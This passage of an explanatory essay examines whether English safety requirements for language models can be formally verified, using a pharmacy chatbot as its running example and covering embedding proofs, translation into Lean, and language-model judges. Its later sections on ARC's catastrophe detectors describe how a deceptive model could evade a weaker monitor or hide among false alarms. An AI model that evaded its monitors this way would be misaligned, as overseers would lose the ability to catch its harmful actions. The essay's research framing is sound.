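There are thousands of ways a patient might ask whether she can take more tablets. To cover many wordings with one proof, researchers usually return to bound propagation. They use an embedding, a function that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The embedding is usually a trained network, and its developers try to place sentences with similar meanings close together. If they succeed, a proof about every point in a small region covers many ways of saying the same thing.

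Most of this research is about classifiers, which label text rather than generate it. The property usually proved is robustness, meaning that the label stays the same when someone makes a typo or replaces a word with a synonym. A survey by Casadio and colleagues lists deterministic proofs for transformers with around a million weights. Another technique, randomised smoothing, works for models with up to about a billion. It makes many randomly changed copies of the input, runs the classifier on each and takes a majority vote. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original classifier, and has a small chance of being wrong.

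Casadio and colleagues investigated how much these proofs establish about real sentences, using two collections of text. In one, half of the 6,800 sentences are questions, or possible questions, about whether the user is talking to a machine. The other has 2,917 queries, about half of them medical. A classifier that recognises medical queries could let a chatbot pass them to a pharmacist instead of answering. For their main experiments, the team used an existing embedding model with 22 million weights and trained a classifier with around 10,000. Their proofs cover only the classifier.

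The team first drew a cube around each robot question and each medical query in the training data, extending 0.005 in every direction. A verifier proved that the classifier gives the right label everywhere inside 89% of the cubes for robot questions and 98% of those for medical queries. The team then generated variations of the sentences, with changes such as typos and different words, and counted how many landed inside a cube. Only 2,821 of 144,500 robot questions (about 2%) and 10 of 11,209 medical queries did, so the proofs, though correct, covered almost nothing that a person might type.

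Cubes ten times as wide contained 38% of the new robot questions and 28% of the new medical queries. But the same verifier could not prove the property for any of the larger robot cubes, and proved it for only 5% of the larger medical ones. The classifier has to give the right label at every point in a cube, and in the 30 dimensions it works in, a cube ten times as wide has 10^30 times the volume.

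The team got better results by making several altered versions of each sentence and using a box around the points where those versions landed as the region. Boxes built from changes to words contained 48% of the new robot questions. The team also trained the classifier to handle the most difficult points in such boxes and used a more precise verifier, which together let them verify up to 46% of the boxes for robot questions and 83% for medical queries. The 48% figure probably overstates the method's coverage, because some of the new sentences came from the same kinds of changes used to build the boxes. It also includes sentences in boxes that the verifier could not prove anything about.

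Even a verified box that contains many sentences may include some with the wrong meaning. This is part of what Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap, the mismatch between regions of the space and the meanings they are supposed to represent. Most points in a box do not correspond to any sentence, and nobody can run the embedding backwards to list the sentences that do fall inside. When they asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If the second sentence lands in the box around the first, a verified classifier is guaranteed to mislabel it as a question about whether the chatbot is human.

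A mistake like this in a filter that blocks risky questions is mostly a nuisance, because the chatbot refuses to answer a harmless question. Letting a dangerous question through is worse. Suppose the pharmacy draws a box around "Can I take these with milk?" and proves that its filter treats every point inside as safe to answer automatically. If "Can I take these with wine?" also falls in the box, the proof guarantees that the filter will let it through.

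The formal specification in these experiments requires every point in a given box to receive a given label, and a verifier can determine whether the classifier meets that requirement. But the researchers chose the box to stand for "sentences that mean the same as this one", and no theorem about the classifier can show that it does. The problem of meaning therefore remains, in the choice of the box instead of the wording of the specification. Casadio and colleagues conclude that a specification is more likely to be wrong here than in many other areas of verification, and say that most papers on verifying language systems ignore this.

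Part of the difficulty is that the boxes depend on automatic changes that are supposed to preserve meaning. To test this, the team asked two annotators to compare 290 altered sentences with the originals. Among a language model's paraphrases of sentences about robots, one annotator thought the original label was still correct in 78% of cases and the other in 70%. They often disagreed about which ones, and across all 290 pairs their agreement about labels was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect. The researchers think this is partly because the labels for robot questions are themselves ambiguous. In one case, both annotators thought a paraphrase was very close in meaning to the original but needed a different label. The original asked whether having feelings would make "you" a computer or a human, and the paraphrase changed "you" to "it", so the question was no longer about the chatbot.

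Casadio and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes such proofs should also report the embedding error, which is the percentage of boxes that contain at least one sentence from the wrong class. This check can expose a bad box that has passed formal verification. But it can only find mistakes among sentences that someone has already labelled, so an embedding error of zero would not prove that the boxes match the intended meaning.

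## Can an English specification be translated into a formal one?

Wadhwa and colleagues had to choose a checker before they could prove anything about toxic language, and Casadio and colleagues had to choose boxes to represent groups of sentences. Both groups used their own judgement to turn an English idea into a formal specification. Researchers have tried to make this step more reliable in two ways. Some give English a formal semantics, so that a computer can calculate what a sentence means. Others ask a language model to translate the English and then look for mistakes in the translation.

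### Giving English a formal semantics

Wing excluded English from the formal languages, but the logician Richard Montague, who published *English as a Formal Language* in 1970, argued that there is no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the languages of logic. He gave each word a mathematical meaning and each rule of grammar a matching mathematical operation. The meaning of a sentence then follows from its words and how they combine, much as the value of (2 + 3) × 4 follows from its numbers and operations.

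Gordon and Matskevich (2023), in *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications*, built a system of this kind inside Lean, a proof assistant. Proof assistants are programs that check every step of a mathematical proof. A Lean user normally has to state a theorem in Lean's own formal language before she can prove it, but this system lets her state it in English. It uses a categorial grammar, which keeps nearly all its knowledge of English in a dictionary called a lexicon. For the sentence "Four is even", the lexicon needs three entries:

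| Word | Grammatical role | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| four | noun phrase (NP) | the number 4 |
| even | adjective (ADJ) | a property that each number either has or lacks |
| is | (NP\S)/ADJ: forms a sentence (S) from an adjective on its right and a noun phrase on its left | λp. λx. p(x): takes a property p and a thing x, and returns the claim that x has p |

"Is" first combines with the adjective on its right, "even". Together they have the role NP\S, which means they need only a noun phrase on their left to form a sentence. The meaning of "is even" is λx. even(x), the function that turns any number x into the claim that x is even. "Four" is the noun phrase, so the whole sentence means even(4), which the user can prove in Lean like any other claim. The same method turns "every natural is non-negative" into ∀n: n ≥ 0, where n ranges over the natural numbers.

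Lean keeps the whole derivation, so anyone can see how the system interpreted each word. This does not prevent bad definitions. Gordon and Matskevich point out that a user could define "monotone" as a property that every function has, and then easily prove that any function is monotone. The derivation would show the bad definition, but a person would have to notice it.

The system covers only "a very small fragment of English", suitable for simple mathematics. The researchers tried it on ten specifications from a textbook on verified programs. Four worked in the textbook's own words, such as "union is commutative". Three needed rewording, often because the original left out what the claim applied to: "insertion maintains sortedness" became "insertion of any natural maintains sortedness". For the other three, the textbook gave only a formula, so the researchers wrote the English themselves.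 Lean translated nine of the ten automatically and failed on the other because it did not find the lexicon entries for two words. The researchers left out an eleventh specification, "multisets in a nested union can be swapped", because they thought most readers would not know what it meant.

Grammar is probably not the main obstacle to covering more English, since linguists have already produced categorial parses of almost 49,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. But each word also needs an exact meaning. *Natural Language Specifications in Proof Assistants* (Gordon and Matskevich, 2022), which describes an earlier version of the system, says that a polished fragment of English for a wide range of specifications is a very long-term goal.

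Specification B shows how much the translation depends on the lexicon. If the pharmacy rewrote it as "every answer is non-misleading", it would have the same form as "every natural is non-negative", and the grammar could translate it as "for every answer a, non-misleading(a)". But someone would still have to write a lexicon entry that defines "non-misleading" as an exact rule, because a formal semantics for English explains how the meanings of words combine and leaves the meaning of each word to whoever writes the lexicon.

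Gordon and Matskevich considered using machine learning for the translation and rejected it. Nothing guarantees that a learned translation is sensible, and when one looks wrong, there is usually no record of why the model produced it and no precise way to correct how it interprets a single word. New programs also tend to introduce new terms, for which there is little training data. In 2023 they added that language models struggle even with basic Boolean reasoning ("and", "or" and "not"). That objection is now much weaker, but the lack of a record is still a problem. If a word is missing from the lexicon, their system rejects the sentence, whereas a language model will usually produce some formula anyway.

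### Letting a language model translate

Most recent work uses language models because they can handle far more English than any hand-written lexicon. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani et al., 2026) describes a typical pipeline. A language model first extracts a list of separate requirements from an informal description. It then discards those that the formal language cannot express or that cannot be checked against the formal model of the system, and translates the rest into formulas. Verification software checks that each formula is grammatical, and a language model judges whether it has the intended meaning.

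The team tested this on descriptions of three robot systems, including one that delivers coffee. They had written 71 requirements for these systems by hand, and the extraction stage missed 28 of them. It often left out strict conditions, such as a guarantee that a task finishes, and in one scenario it omitted battery charge and human fatigue. It also added plausible requirements that were not in the text, such as a safe following distance.

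At the second stage, the researchers considered 19 of the 71 requirements impossible to verify formally in their setting. The model correctly discarded 14 of these and wrongly discarded three of the other 52. The third stage produced 72 formulas, of which 69 were grammatical. Twenty-five matched the researchers' versions exactly, and the judge, itself a language model, accepted another 31 as equivalent. This gives an accuracy of 77.8%, more than half of which depends on the judge's assessments.

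These tests gave each stage correct input, so they did not measure how errors build up across stages. If the stages failed independently, roughly 44% of the original requirements would still be correct after all three. Accuracy also varies greatly with the task. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language were correct in meaning. However, they consider the evidence for most of their survey's main claims very uncertain.

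The second stage matters most for the pharmacy. If its instructions to the model include both specifications, this stage might well keep A and discard B as impossible to check. That would be the right decision, but if the pharmacy later announced that "all formal requirements have been verified", the announcement would not cover the requirement patients probably care about most. The pharmacy would need to publish the discarded requirements alongside the proof.

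### Translating back into English

A pharmacist who cannot read formulas may still be able to check one if somebody explains it in English. Amster and Baker automate this process in claimcheck. One model receives the formal statement and describes in English what the statement guarantees. It isn't given the original requirement, because it might repeat the requirement instead of describing the statement. A second model then compares the description with the requirement.

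In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of a list, but the formal version removes the last one. The first model translated the formal version back into English, writing that the result contains "all elements except the last one", and the second model detected the conflict. The milligram rule would probably fail in the same way. Its translation would be that no answer contains a number above 4,000 followed by "mg", and a pharmacist could see at once that this doesn't cover tablets.

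To measure how well this works, the team assembled 3,234 pairs of English requirements and formal statements in four formal languages. The requirements came from textbook programs and a mathematics competition. In 1,380 pairs, the two sides do not match, mostly because one side was deliberately damaged. All 182 of the mismatched pairs about programs still pass formal verification, so a verifier alone would have caught none of them. The team also rewrote 1,029 of the faithful statements without changing their meaning, for example by adding a double negation, because otherwise a judge could have scored well just by noticing which statements looked edited.

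The team scored each method by averaging the share of faithful translations it accepted and the share of faulty ones it flagged. A model that saw the requirement and the formal statement together scored 80% to 84%, depending on the language. It reached 83% to 89% when the prompt also listed harmless rewrites and common mistakes. Claimcheck scored 88% to 93%.

Most of this improvement came from fewer false alarms. In Lean, claimcheck missed about 12% of the faulty translations, while the single model with the list missed 4%. A pharmacy would presumably rather recheck a good rule than rely on a bad one, so for Lean the simpler method may be safer despite its lower average. Claimcheck still raised many false alarms in one language, Rocq, where it rejected 22% of the faithful translations.

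Hiding the requirement from the first model seems to help. When the team let that model see it, claimcheck caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the faulty translations. But the advantage of translating back depends on how good the judge is. In a version where the judge also saw the formal statement, weaker models gained a lot, while Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, scored within a point of its score in a single call with the list.

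These results may not carry over to mistakes that translators make naturally. In two of the languages, more than 80% of the faulty statements just negate the correct one, which makes them easy to spot. Amster and Baker mention an earlier study, *Mathesis*, that used statements written by a model and labelled by people. Translating back scored 0.65 in that study, against 0.85 for direct comparison, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Natural mistakes are also common. When the developers of another benchmark checked their own formal specifications, they found that roughly 10% were too weak and about one in six were bad translations of the task.

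The test's requirements also come from programming and mathematics, where the English usually has a settled meaning, so the team could label each pair as matching or not. The pharmacy would lack this advantage, because people would often disagree about the correct label for specification B.

### Comparing several translations

If a requirement has two plausible readings, a model may translate it differently on different attempts. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, use this variation to find ambiguous requirements. Their tool, VERIMED, uses a model to generate five independent translations of each requirement. It then compares them in pairs using a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas. For each pair, the solver searches for a situation that one translation allows and the other forbids. If no such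 situation exists, the two translations are logically equivalent, even if they look different.

The tool flagged 12 of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine (19%). Many of the problems concerned the ends of ranges. For example, the document gives one rule for blood flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another for "200 to 400 mL/min", so it is unclear which rule applies at exactly 200 mL/min. The solver reported this value as the point of disagreement, and the model used it to rewrite the requirement. After up to five rounds of rewriting, all five translations agreed for every requirement.

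The leaflet's limit has a similar problem. Suppose an adult takes 1,000 mg every six hours, starting at midnight. If "in 24 hours" excludes the following midnight, she takes four doses, or 4,000 mg, which is allowed. Counting both midnights makes it five doses, or 5,000 mg, which exceeds the limit. A solver would find this schedule immediately, and any pharmacist could say which reading the leaflet intends. The method is most useful here because it turns a vague worry about wording into a concrete question that an expert can answer.

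A person still needs to answer it, because when the model rewrites a requirement until its translations agree, it removes the ambiguity but may pick the wrong reading. VERIMED therefore shows the final wording to the user for review.

Agreement between translations is also weak evidence that they are right, since five translations by the same model can share a mistake. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that they measure faithfulness only indirectly, through several signals. In one check, they translated each formula back into English and then into a formula again, and all 64 results were logically equivalent to the originals. On a second set of 144 requirements, for a pump that delivers painkillers, 135 passed this check at first and the other nine passed after one round of repair. The errors included dropping the "otherwise" part of a rule and mixing up the values of a setting.

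Yet one of the 64 dialysis requirements probably still had a faulty translation. It describes what the machine does when the conductivity of the dialysis fluid leaves the permitted range. Another requirement states that the conductivity "must be within" that range. An engineer would read the two together to mean that the machine should keep the conductivity in range and protect the patient if it leaves. The formal version treats the second requirement as always true, so the conductivity can never leave the range and the first requirement has no effect. The solver flagged the first requirement as redundant, and Hall and Eiers recommend that an engineer inspect such cases. The back-and-forth test did not reveal the problem, because it left both formulas unchanged.

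The researchers also changed each of the 64 requirements to introduce a fault, such as a wrong threshold. In 63 cases, the new translation differed logically from the old one, so the translations reflected details that matter for safety. None of the faults made the set of requirements contradict itself, so checking only for consistency would have missed them all.

This approach needs a fixed list of the quantities and states that a formula may mention. For the dialysis machine, the list had 85 entries, such as temperatures and alarm states. Specification B has no obvious equivalent. If the pharmacy added an entry called "misleading", all five translations would probably require "misleading" to be false. Because they agreed, the solver would report no ambiguity, even though nobody had defined when an answer counts as misleading.

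### Testing a translation on examples

When an expert has already written a correct formal specification, a computer can try to prove that a model's version is equivalent to it. This test is precise, but the proofs are hard to find. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of only 0.6% on CLEVER, a benchmark that requires equivalence proofs as well as verified programs. Such a low score is weak evidence about how well models translate, because the specification may be wrong or the model may just have failed to find the proof.

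Yang and colleagues test specifications on examples instead. One task is to sort the items in every third position of a list, starting with the first, and leave the others in place. Given 5, 1, 2, 3, a program should return 3, 1, 2, 5. A good specification accepts this output and rejects a wrong one, such as the original list. The team had about 756 correct examples for each of 164 small programming tasks, and they made ten incorrect ones per task by introducing bugs into working programs. A model had to prove that the specification accepts each correct example. The specification failed if a model could prove that it accepts an incorrect one.

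The best translator, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28% of the tasks, and GPT-5 passed on 15%. The most common failure was breaking the grammar of the formal language. The best model wrote invalid formulas for 22% of the tasks, and the worst for 92%. In the tests, specifications that accepted every correct example also rejected every incorrect one.

The figure of 28% is a poor estimate of how often the model translates correctly. The team also wrote its own specifications for all 164 tasks, and the same model could prove that these accept all the correct examples for only 30% of the tasks. Most of the remaining failures are therefore probably failures to find proofs. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, and later ones may be considerably better at both translating and proving.

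Examples would suit specification A. The pharmacy could require its rule to reject "Take two tablets every four hours" and accept "Taking 5,000 mg in a day can damage your liver". The milligram rule fails both tests. Examples cannot show that a rule is right in every case, but they let people who know what they want check a formula they cannot read.

### A proved theorem can still be the wrong one

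Mathematics is a favourable test of translation because mathematicians define their terms carefully. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from its models, each settling or making substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, linked to a public collection of formal versions in Lean. Lean checks every step of a formal proof, so readers do not have to trust the model's reasoning.

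Readers have to trust that the formal theorem means the same thing as the English one. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a post on a company blog, says of the release that someone still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it is the question that matters. Lean cannot do this because it receives only the formal version.

A small mistake in translation can make a formal theorem much easier to prove than the English claim. Suppose a model presents a Lean proof as showing that infinitely many pairs of different primes are at most 2 apart, a version of the twin prime conjecture. The formal theorem is that there are infinitely many pairs of different primes p and q with p − q ≤ 2. The mistake is easy to miss. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean sets 3 − 101 equal to 0. Every pair made of 3 and a larger prime therefore qualifies, and the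 theorem is trivial because there are infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept the proof, even though it doesn't establish the twin prime conjecture.

An experienced Lean user would catch this error quickly because the statement is one line long and she knows how subtraction works in Lean. Someone checking a theorem needs to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is. A specification for a question-answering model can be checked the same way only if it is short enough to read and people accept the definitions of its terms.

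### Translating the leaflet's specifications

Specifications translate well when their terms refer to things that a computer already records, such as numbers, categories and events. For example, the data access rule "Only a patient's own pharmacist may open her record" becomes "For every user u and record r, if u opens r, then u is the pharmacist assigned to the owner of r." The pharmacy's database already stores who opened each record and which pharmacist is assigned to each patient. Specifications of many programs' behaviour translate well for the same reason, as the sorting examples show.

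The arithmetic in specification A translates too. If an adult takes n tablets of s milligrams every h hours, the rule is:

> n × s × ⌈24/h⌉ ≤ 4,000

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean "round up to a whole number", so ⌈24/h⌉ is the number of doses that fit into 24 hours, not counting one taken exactly at the end. Two 500 mg tablets every four hours give 2 × 500 × 6 = 6,000 mg, which breaks the rule. The same dose every six hours gives exactly 4,000 mg, which meets it. The pharmacy could add a lower maximum for younger patients and a term for other medicines that contain the drug.

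But this formula applies to numbers, and the model writes sentences. A dialysis machine gets its temperature from a sensor, whereas the pharmacy would have to extract n, s and h from the model's text. "Keep taking them until the pain stops" gives no value for any of them. The pharmacy could avoid this problem by having the model fill in a form with the number of tablets, their strength and the interval. Ordinary software would then check the formula and turn the form into a sentence. Specification A would be fully formal for every dose in the system's output, but patients would get standard sentences about doses instead of replies written for their question.

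Specification B can also be easily put into logical notation. One possible formula would mean that, for every patient and every answer, reading the answer does not cause the patient to believe anything false. But nobody has exact rules for what patients come to believe or for which beliefs are false, so the formula would be as hard to apply as the English sentence.

The pharmacy could still translate parts of B. It could require any answer about doses to include the alcohol warning if the question mentions drinking, and write similar rules for liver disease or pregnancy. Programmers could make such rules fairly exact with lists of words, and each rule would prevent one known way of misleading a patient. But even a hundred rules would cover only the dangers somebody had thought of. If claimcheck translated the list back into English, it would produce a hundred instructions about warnings,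 and the pharmacist would see that together they do not mean "never mislead the patient".

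## Can a model that understands English serve as the specification?

A hundred rules about warnings would not cover everything that "never mislead the patient" forbids, but a language model can use that sentence directly. The pharmacy can give specification B, a leaflet, a question and an answer to a model, which will return a verdict even if the answer misleads in a way that nobody thought to list. The argument that English rules out verification assumes that no rule settles every case. One reply is that a trained model is a rule that does, and that models now understand English well enough for their verdicts to serve as the missing definition.

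Whether a model's verdicts are good enough is an empirical question, separate from the mathematical question of whether it gives an exact verdict on every text. Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have both developed versions of this idea, and they are much more confident about the mathematics than about the quality of the verdicts. They mostly assume that a good enough judge exists, or that someone could build one, and ask what would follow.

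### Whose understanding?

The pharmacy could ask the question-answering model itself, after each answer, whether that answer misleads, since the model can presumably explain what "misleading" means. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) discuss a related idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so a developer might instead require that the chatbot never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful. Verifying this would require a reliable way to extract the model's beliefs, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider difficult for a black box, a system whose inner workings people cannot interpret.

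The pharmacy can't reliably check the model's answers by asking the model, because its judgment is another output of the system the pharmacy wants to verify. If the model learned the wrong limit for people who drink alcohol, it will probably give a bad answer and then approve it.

A more ambitious idea is to find the network's internal representation of a concept and use it in the proof. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a hypothetical network that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour. ARC wants to distinguish predictions that a diamond will actually stay in the vault from predictions that someone will tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to stay. If the network represents this difference internally, researchers might be able to find that representation and use it in a specification without defining "actually".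 For the pharmacy, this would mean finding the part of the model that represents whether a patient will end up believing something false.

ARC hopes to do this by learning why the diamond normally appears on camera and flagging cases where it appears for a different reason. In an example from Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), a robber attacks with tiny robots, which were never in the training examples, and the AI guarding the vault shoots them down. The diamond really does stay in the vault, but it is hard to say whether it stays "for the usual reason", so the approach replaces one vague word, "actually", with another, "usual". The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one researcher's opinion, says that nobody has yet turned this hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture.

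Matolcsi points out that the question becomes well defined if developers also have a slow model that they trust. An anomaly is then any case in which the fast model acts differently from how the slow one would. This is one way to use a separate model as a judge, the most developed version of the reply.

### A judge is a mathematical function

Suppose the pharmacy uses a second language model, C, as its judge. C takes specification B, the leaflet, the patient's question and the answer as input, and outputs 1 to flag the answer or 0 to pass it. If the pharmacy fixes C's weights, its instructions and the way the chip rounds numbers, and runs it at temperature 0, C gives exactly one verdict, C(x, y), for each pair of question x and answer y.

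The statement "C(x, y) = 0" therefore has a formal semantics, even though "y does not mislead" has none. It fits Wing's definition of a formal specification, with pairs of texts as the objects and the judge's calculation as the precise rule. In effect, the weights are a compressed form of a table of verdicts that is far too long to write out. The calculation also gives a definite verdict in vague cases, such as how late in an answer the alcohol warning can come, though the boundary is arbitrary.

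The model and its judge can then be joined into one composed system, written C∘M, which takes a question and outputs "flagged" or "not flagged". The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* observes that if C is a neural network, the composed system is just a larger neural network. The universal claim becomes:

> For every question x in X, C(x, M(x)) = 0.

The probabilistic claim becomes:

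> On questions drawn from D, the probability that C(x, M(x)) = 1 is at most ε.

Both are ordinary mathematical statements about a calculation. *Low probability estimation in language models*, a post about Wu and Hilton's experiments, requires only that C be a "computable boolean property of outputs", meaning a computer can determine whether it is true or false of each output. A judge's verdict is such a property, as was the verdict of Wadhwa and colleagues' toxicity checker, but the judge's input now also includes an English sentence.

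That sentence is only a small part of the specification, because the verdict also depends on every weight in C. If the pharmacy changes "mislead" to "deceive", or replaces C with a newer model, the specification changes and the old proof no longer applies. Like the formal rules, C cannot use outside facts that are missing from its input and its training. The pharmacy could let C search the web for the current limit, but the verdict would then depend on more than x and y.

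A judge gives the verifier the formal object it needs, which answers the argument's first premise. It does not answer the third, that a formal replacement either covers less than the English or relies on a further informal judgement. People still have to judge whether C's verdicts match the intended meaning of specification B. Hatfield-Dodds would probably say that this only moves the problem. But the problem seems easier to handle in this form, because pharmacists can compare C's verdicts with their own, one answer at a time.

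### Christiano's three proposals

In 2018, Christiano looked for ways to guarantee that an AI system never gives an output its overseer would consider catastrophically bad, even on rare or unfamiliar inputs. He suggested three ways to verify this without a written specification.

The simplest option Christiano considered was to train a model of the overseer and use it as the specification. A verifier cannot work directly with the overseer, who is a person or a group of people, but it can work with a model that predicts their judgements. Christiano accepted that this shifts the problem to the model of the overseer. He thought it still helped, because developers need the overseer model only during verification. It can therefore be much slower than the model that patients use, and verification would transfer its reliability to that faster model.

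One critic expected a worst-case guarantee to need far more queries to the specification than training needs, with the gap growing as the environment becomes more complex. Christiano argued that this depends on the property. If the property is easy to satisfy, meaning that some model close to the trained one always has it, verification may not add many queries. "Never recommend a lethal dose" might be easy in this sense, since a model has to change very little to stop recommending one, but "never mislead" probably isn't.

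Christiano's next proposal relied on amplification, or building a stronger overseer out of a weaker one, for example by letting many copies work on a problem together. If developers have a trusted model of the weaker overseer, they can construct a trusted model of the stronger one, use it to verify the next system, and repeat. The first round is still a problem because there is no earlier overseer to rely on. Christiano hoped that developers could limit this round to a narrow range of questions or to weak models, or could replace the human with a few simple, explicit rules of reasoning.

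He called his last proposal "verification" without specification. In it, an adversary searches for an input that makes the system misbehave. There are too many inputs to check each one, so verifiers get a shorter proof that no such input exists by allowing the adversary to do things that no real input can do. In the bound propagation example, the verifier allowed y to be 2 while a was 0, which never happens. If an adversary with these extra powers still cannot cause a failure, no real input can.

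Christiano suggested setting this stronger adversary against a judge instead of a formal property. The judge would have to give verdicts on impossible situations as well as real answers, and it is unclear what those verdicts would mean. He wrote that the result would have a subtle statistical interpretation instead of being a traditional certificate. He found none of the three proposals satisfactory on its own, but together they made him optimistic that verification could be useful.

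### How a judge compares with other specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. They rank ways of specifying safety on a scale from 0 to 7, by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The right-hand column applies their scale to the pharmacy.

| Level | Kind of specification | What the pharmacy might do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Put the model online without any requirement |
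| 1 | People judge the system by intuition | Ask pharmacists to read some answers |
| 2 | English, interpreted by a black-box AI system | Have a judge apply specification B |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Use the milligram rule |
| 4 | Logic that uses neural networks for some concepts | Require an alcohol warning, as detected by one network, whenever another detects drinking in the question |
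| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | Have pharmacists check AI-written rules for each medicine |
| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | Define "misleading" in full by hand |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want | Nothing realistic |

A judge that reads English is at level 2, below the milligram rule, even though a competent judge in the pharmacy would probably flag "Take two tablets every four hours" and the milligram rule passes it. The order makes more sense if the scale ranks specifications by how well people can inspect them. Anyone can see what the milligram rule misses by reading it, which is impossible with the judge's billions of weights. At level 4, people can at least read the logic and test each network on a narrower question.

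Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a proxy for people's judgements of harm may do well in tests and match those judgements in normal situations, but stop matching them once a system optimises for it. This problem, known as Goodhart's law, implies that a specification may need to be very accurate if the system is good at planning. They add that "harm" is vague, and that requirements never to lie have similar problems.

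They are more optimistic about the longer term, because AI systems could help people write specifications, for example by finding cases where two candidate specifications give different results. They also mention that harm could be defined by how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. This is close to Christiano's overseer, and a verifier would likewise need a model of those people to use it.

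### Catastrophe detectors

ARC applies the idea to a narrower class of failures. It calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth would qualify, whereas a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would be undesirable but not catastrophic. ARC calls a judge that flags such behaviour a catastrophe detector. In its main example, M is a powerful engineering assistant that reads project descriptions and suggests actions, and C flags any action that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device.

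The narrow definition makes judging easier. If the pharmacy's detector flagged only answers that could lead a patient to take a fatal overdose, most answers would be far from the boundary, and people would disagree about far fewer of them than under specification B. But the detector would also miss most of the ways an answer can mislead.

To be useful, a detector must have a reasonable chance of catching anything catastrophic that M might output, and it must be possible to find a useful M that almost never triggers it. ARC's default plan is to use a weaker AI system that people trust, and to compensate for its weakness. The weaker system could get more time than M, so that it can examine every part of a proposed action. It could question M about the purpose of each part and look for inconsistencies in the replies. It could also run experiments to check M's claims, and flag anything it does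 not understand.

These advantages would make the detector slow, and ARC assumes that developers can use it in training but can't run it on every output afterwards. Otherwise, a much simpler solution would be for the pharmacy to run C on each answer and replace every flagged one with "Ask your pharmacist". As long as C never flags that sentence, the filter guarantees that patients never receive a flagged answer, without any analysis of M. ARC notes that filtering can itself be dangerous in high-stakes situations where no safe fallback exists, though a pharmacy usually has one.

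ARC says it does not currently know how to build a detector with both properties, and it describes two ways its default plan could fail. First, if M is much more capable than the weaker system, M might suggest a catastrophic action that the weaker system could not recognise. A deceptive M that could identify such actions could take them and still appear safe. Second, harmless actions may fool the detector, much as small changes to a picture can fool an image classifier. If harmless models trigger the detector often enough, the false alarms will hide a deceptive model's rare slips.

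Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, also worries in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that even if people can trust the weaker model when it answers quickly, they may not be able to trust it after it has debated with copies of itself for a very long time. He does not find it entirely implausible that someone could build a trustworthy detector this way, but he says ARC mostly wanted to use the assumption as an intermediate step and hoped to do without it later.

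ARC has put little work into building detectors because it thinks the other half of the problem is more likely to fail. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) says that how to define a catastrophe remains an issue, but that calculating the probability of an event someone has already defined is a separate, purely formal problem. ARC's 2026 overview says that the plan still needs a "mathematically well-defined function" that scores a model's outputs, even a slow and impractical one, and calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. ARC's work shows what such a judge would be for but leaves mostly open whether one exists, so it gives only weak support to the claim that models already understand English well enough.

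### From flags to violations

Suppose someone proves that the judge flags at most a share ε of M's answers to questions drawn from D. The pharmacy wants to know the share of answers that really mislead, which we can call v. The link between them is the judge's recall, r, the share of M's real violations that it flags. Correctly flagged answers make up r × v of the total. They cannot outnumber all flagged answers, so r × v ≤ ε, and therefore:

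> v ≤ ε / r

If ε is one in a million and recall is 0.95, at most about 1.05 answers in a million are violations. If recall is only 0.001, the same proof allows up to one in a thousand. A pharmacy that answers a million questions a year could then give up to 1,000 misleading answers, rather than about one. The pharmacy cannot use the verifier to find out which case it is in, because recall depends on what specification B means.

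The formula uses recall on M's own violations, and the pharmacy has to estimate that recall from examples. If M is a good model, it produces few violations, so the pharmacy may have to use bad answers from other models or people, and the estimate may then be badly wrong.

For example, suppose an early version of M gives 1,000 misleading answers per million, and C flags 950 of them. The developers then train M until C flags nothing. If the training removes only the violations that C can detect, the other 50 remain. C's recall falls from 95% to zero, because it misses every violation that is left. If the pharmacy puts the old recall of 95% into the formula with ε = 0, it gets a violation rate of zero, when the true rate is 50 in a million. Patients are still much better off, since they get one-twentieth as many misleading answers as before. But the proof that C never flags M adds no evidence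 against violations that C cannot detect.

This problem is unavoidable for the universal claim. If C provably never flags M, then C misses every violation that M can still commit. To conclude that M never misleads anyone, the pharmacy needs to know that C would flag every misleading answer M could give to a question in X. Even 99.99% recall on a set of test cases does not establish this. The evidence is stronger if the test cases resemble the answers M gives after training, and if the developers did not use C to train M.

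Low recall matters less for ARC's purpose, which is mainly to distinguish deceptive models from harmless ones. ARC argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a model to stumble on, so a deceptive model should trigger the detector far more often than a harmless one, even if both rates are tiny. In a variation on the vault example, a skilled tamperer might get caught one time in a trillion, and ARC hopes to detect and reduce even that probability. This works only if the detector has some chance of catching each kind of catastrophe. The pharmacy wants to know how many patients its model misleads, so it also needs a good estimate of recall.

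### False alarms

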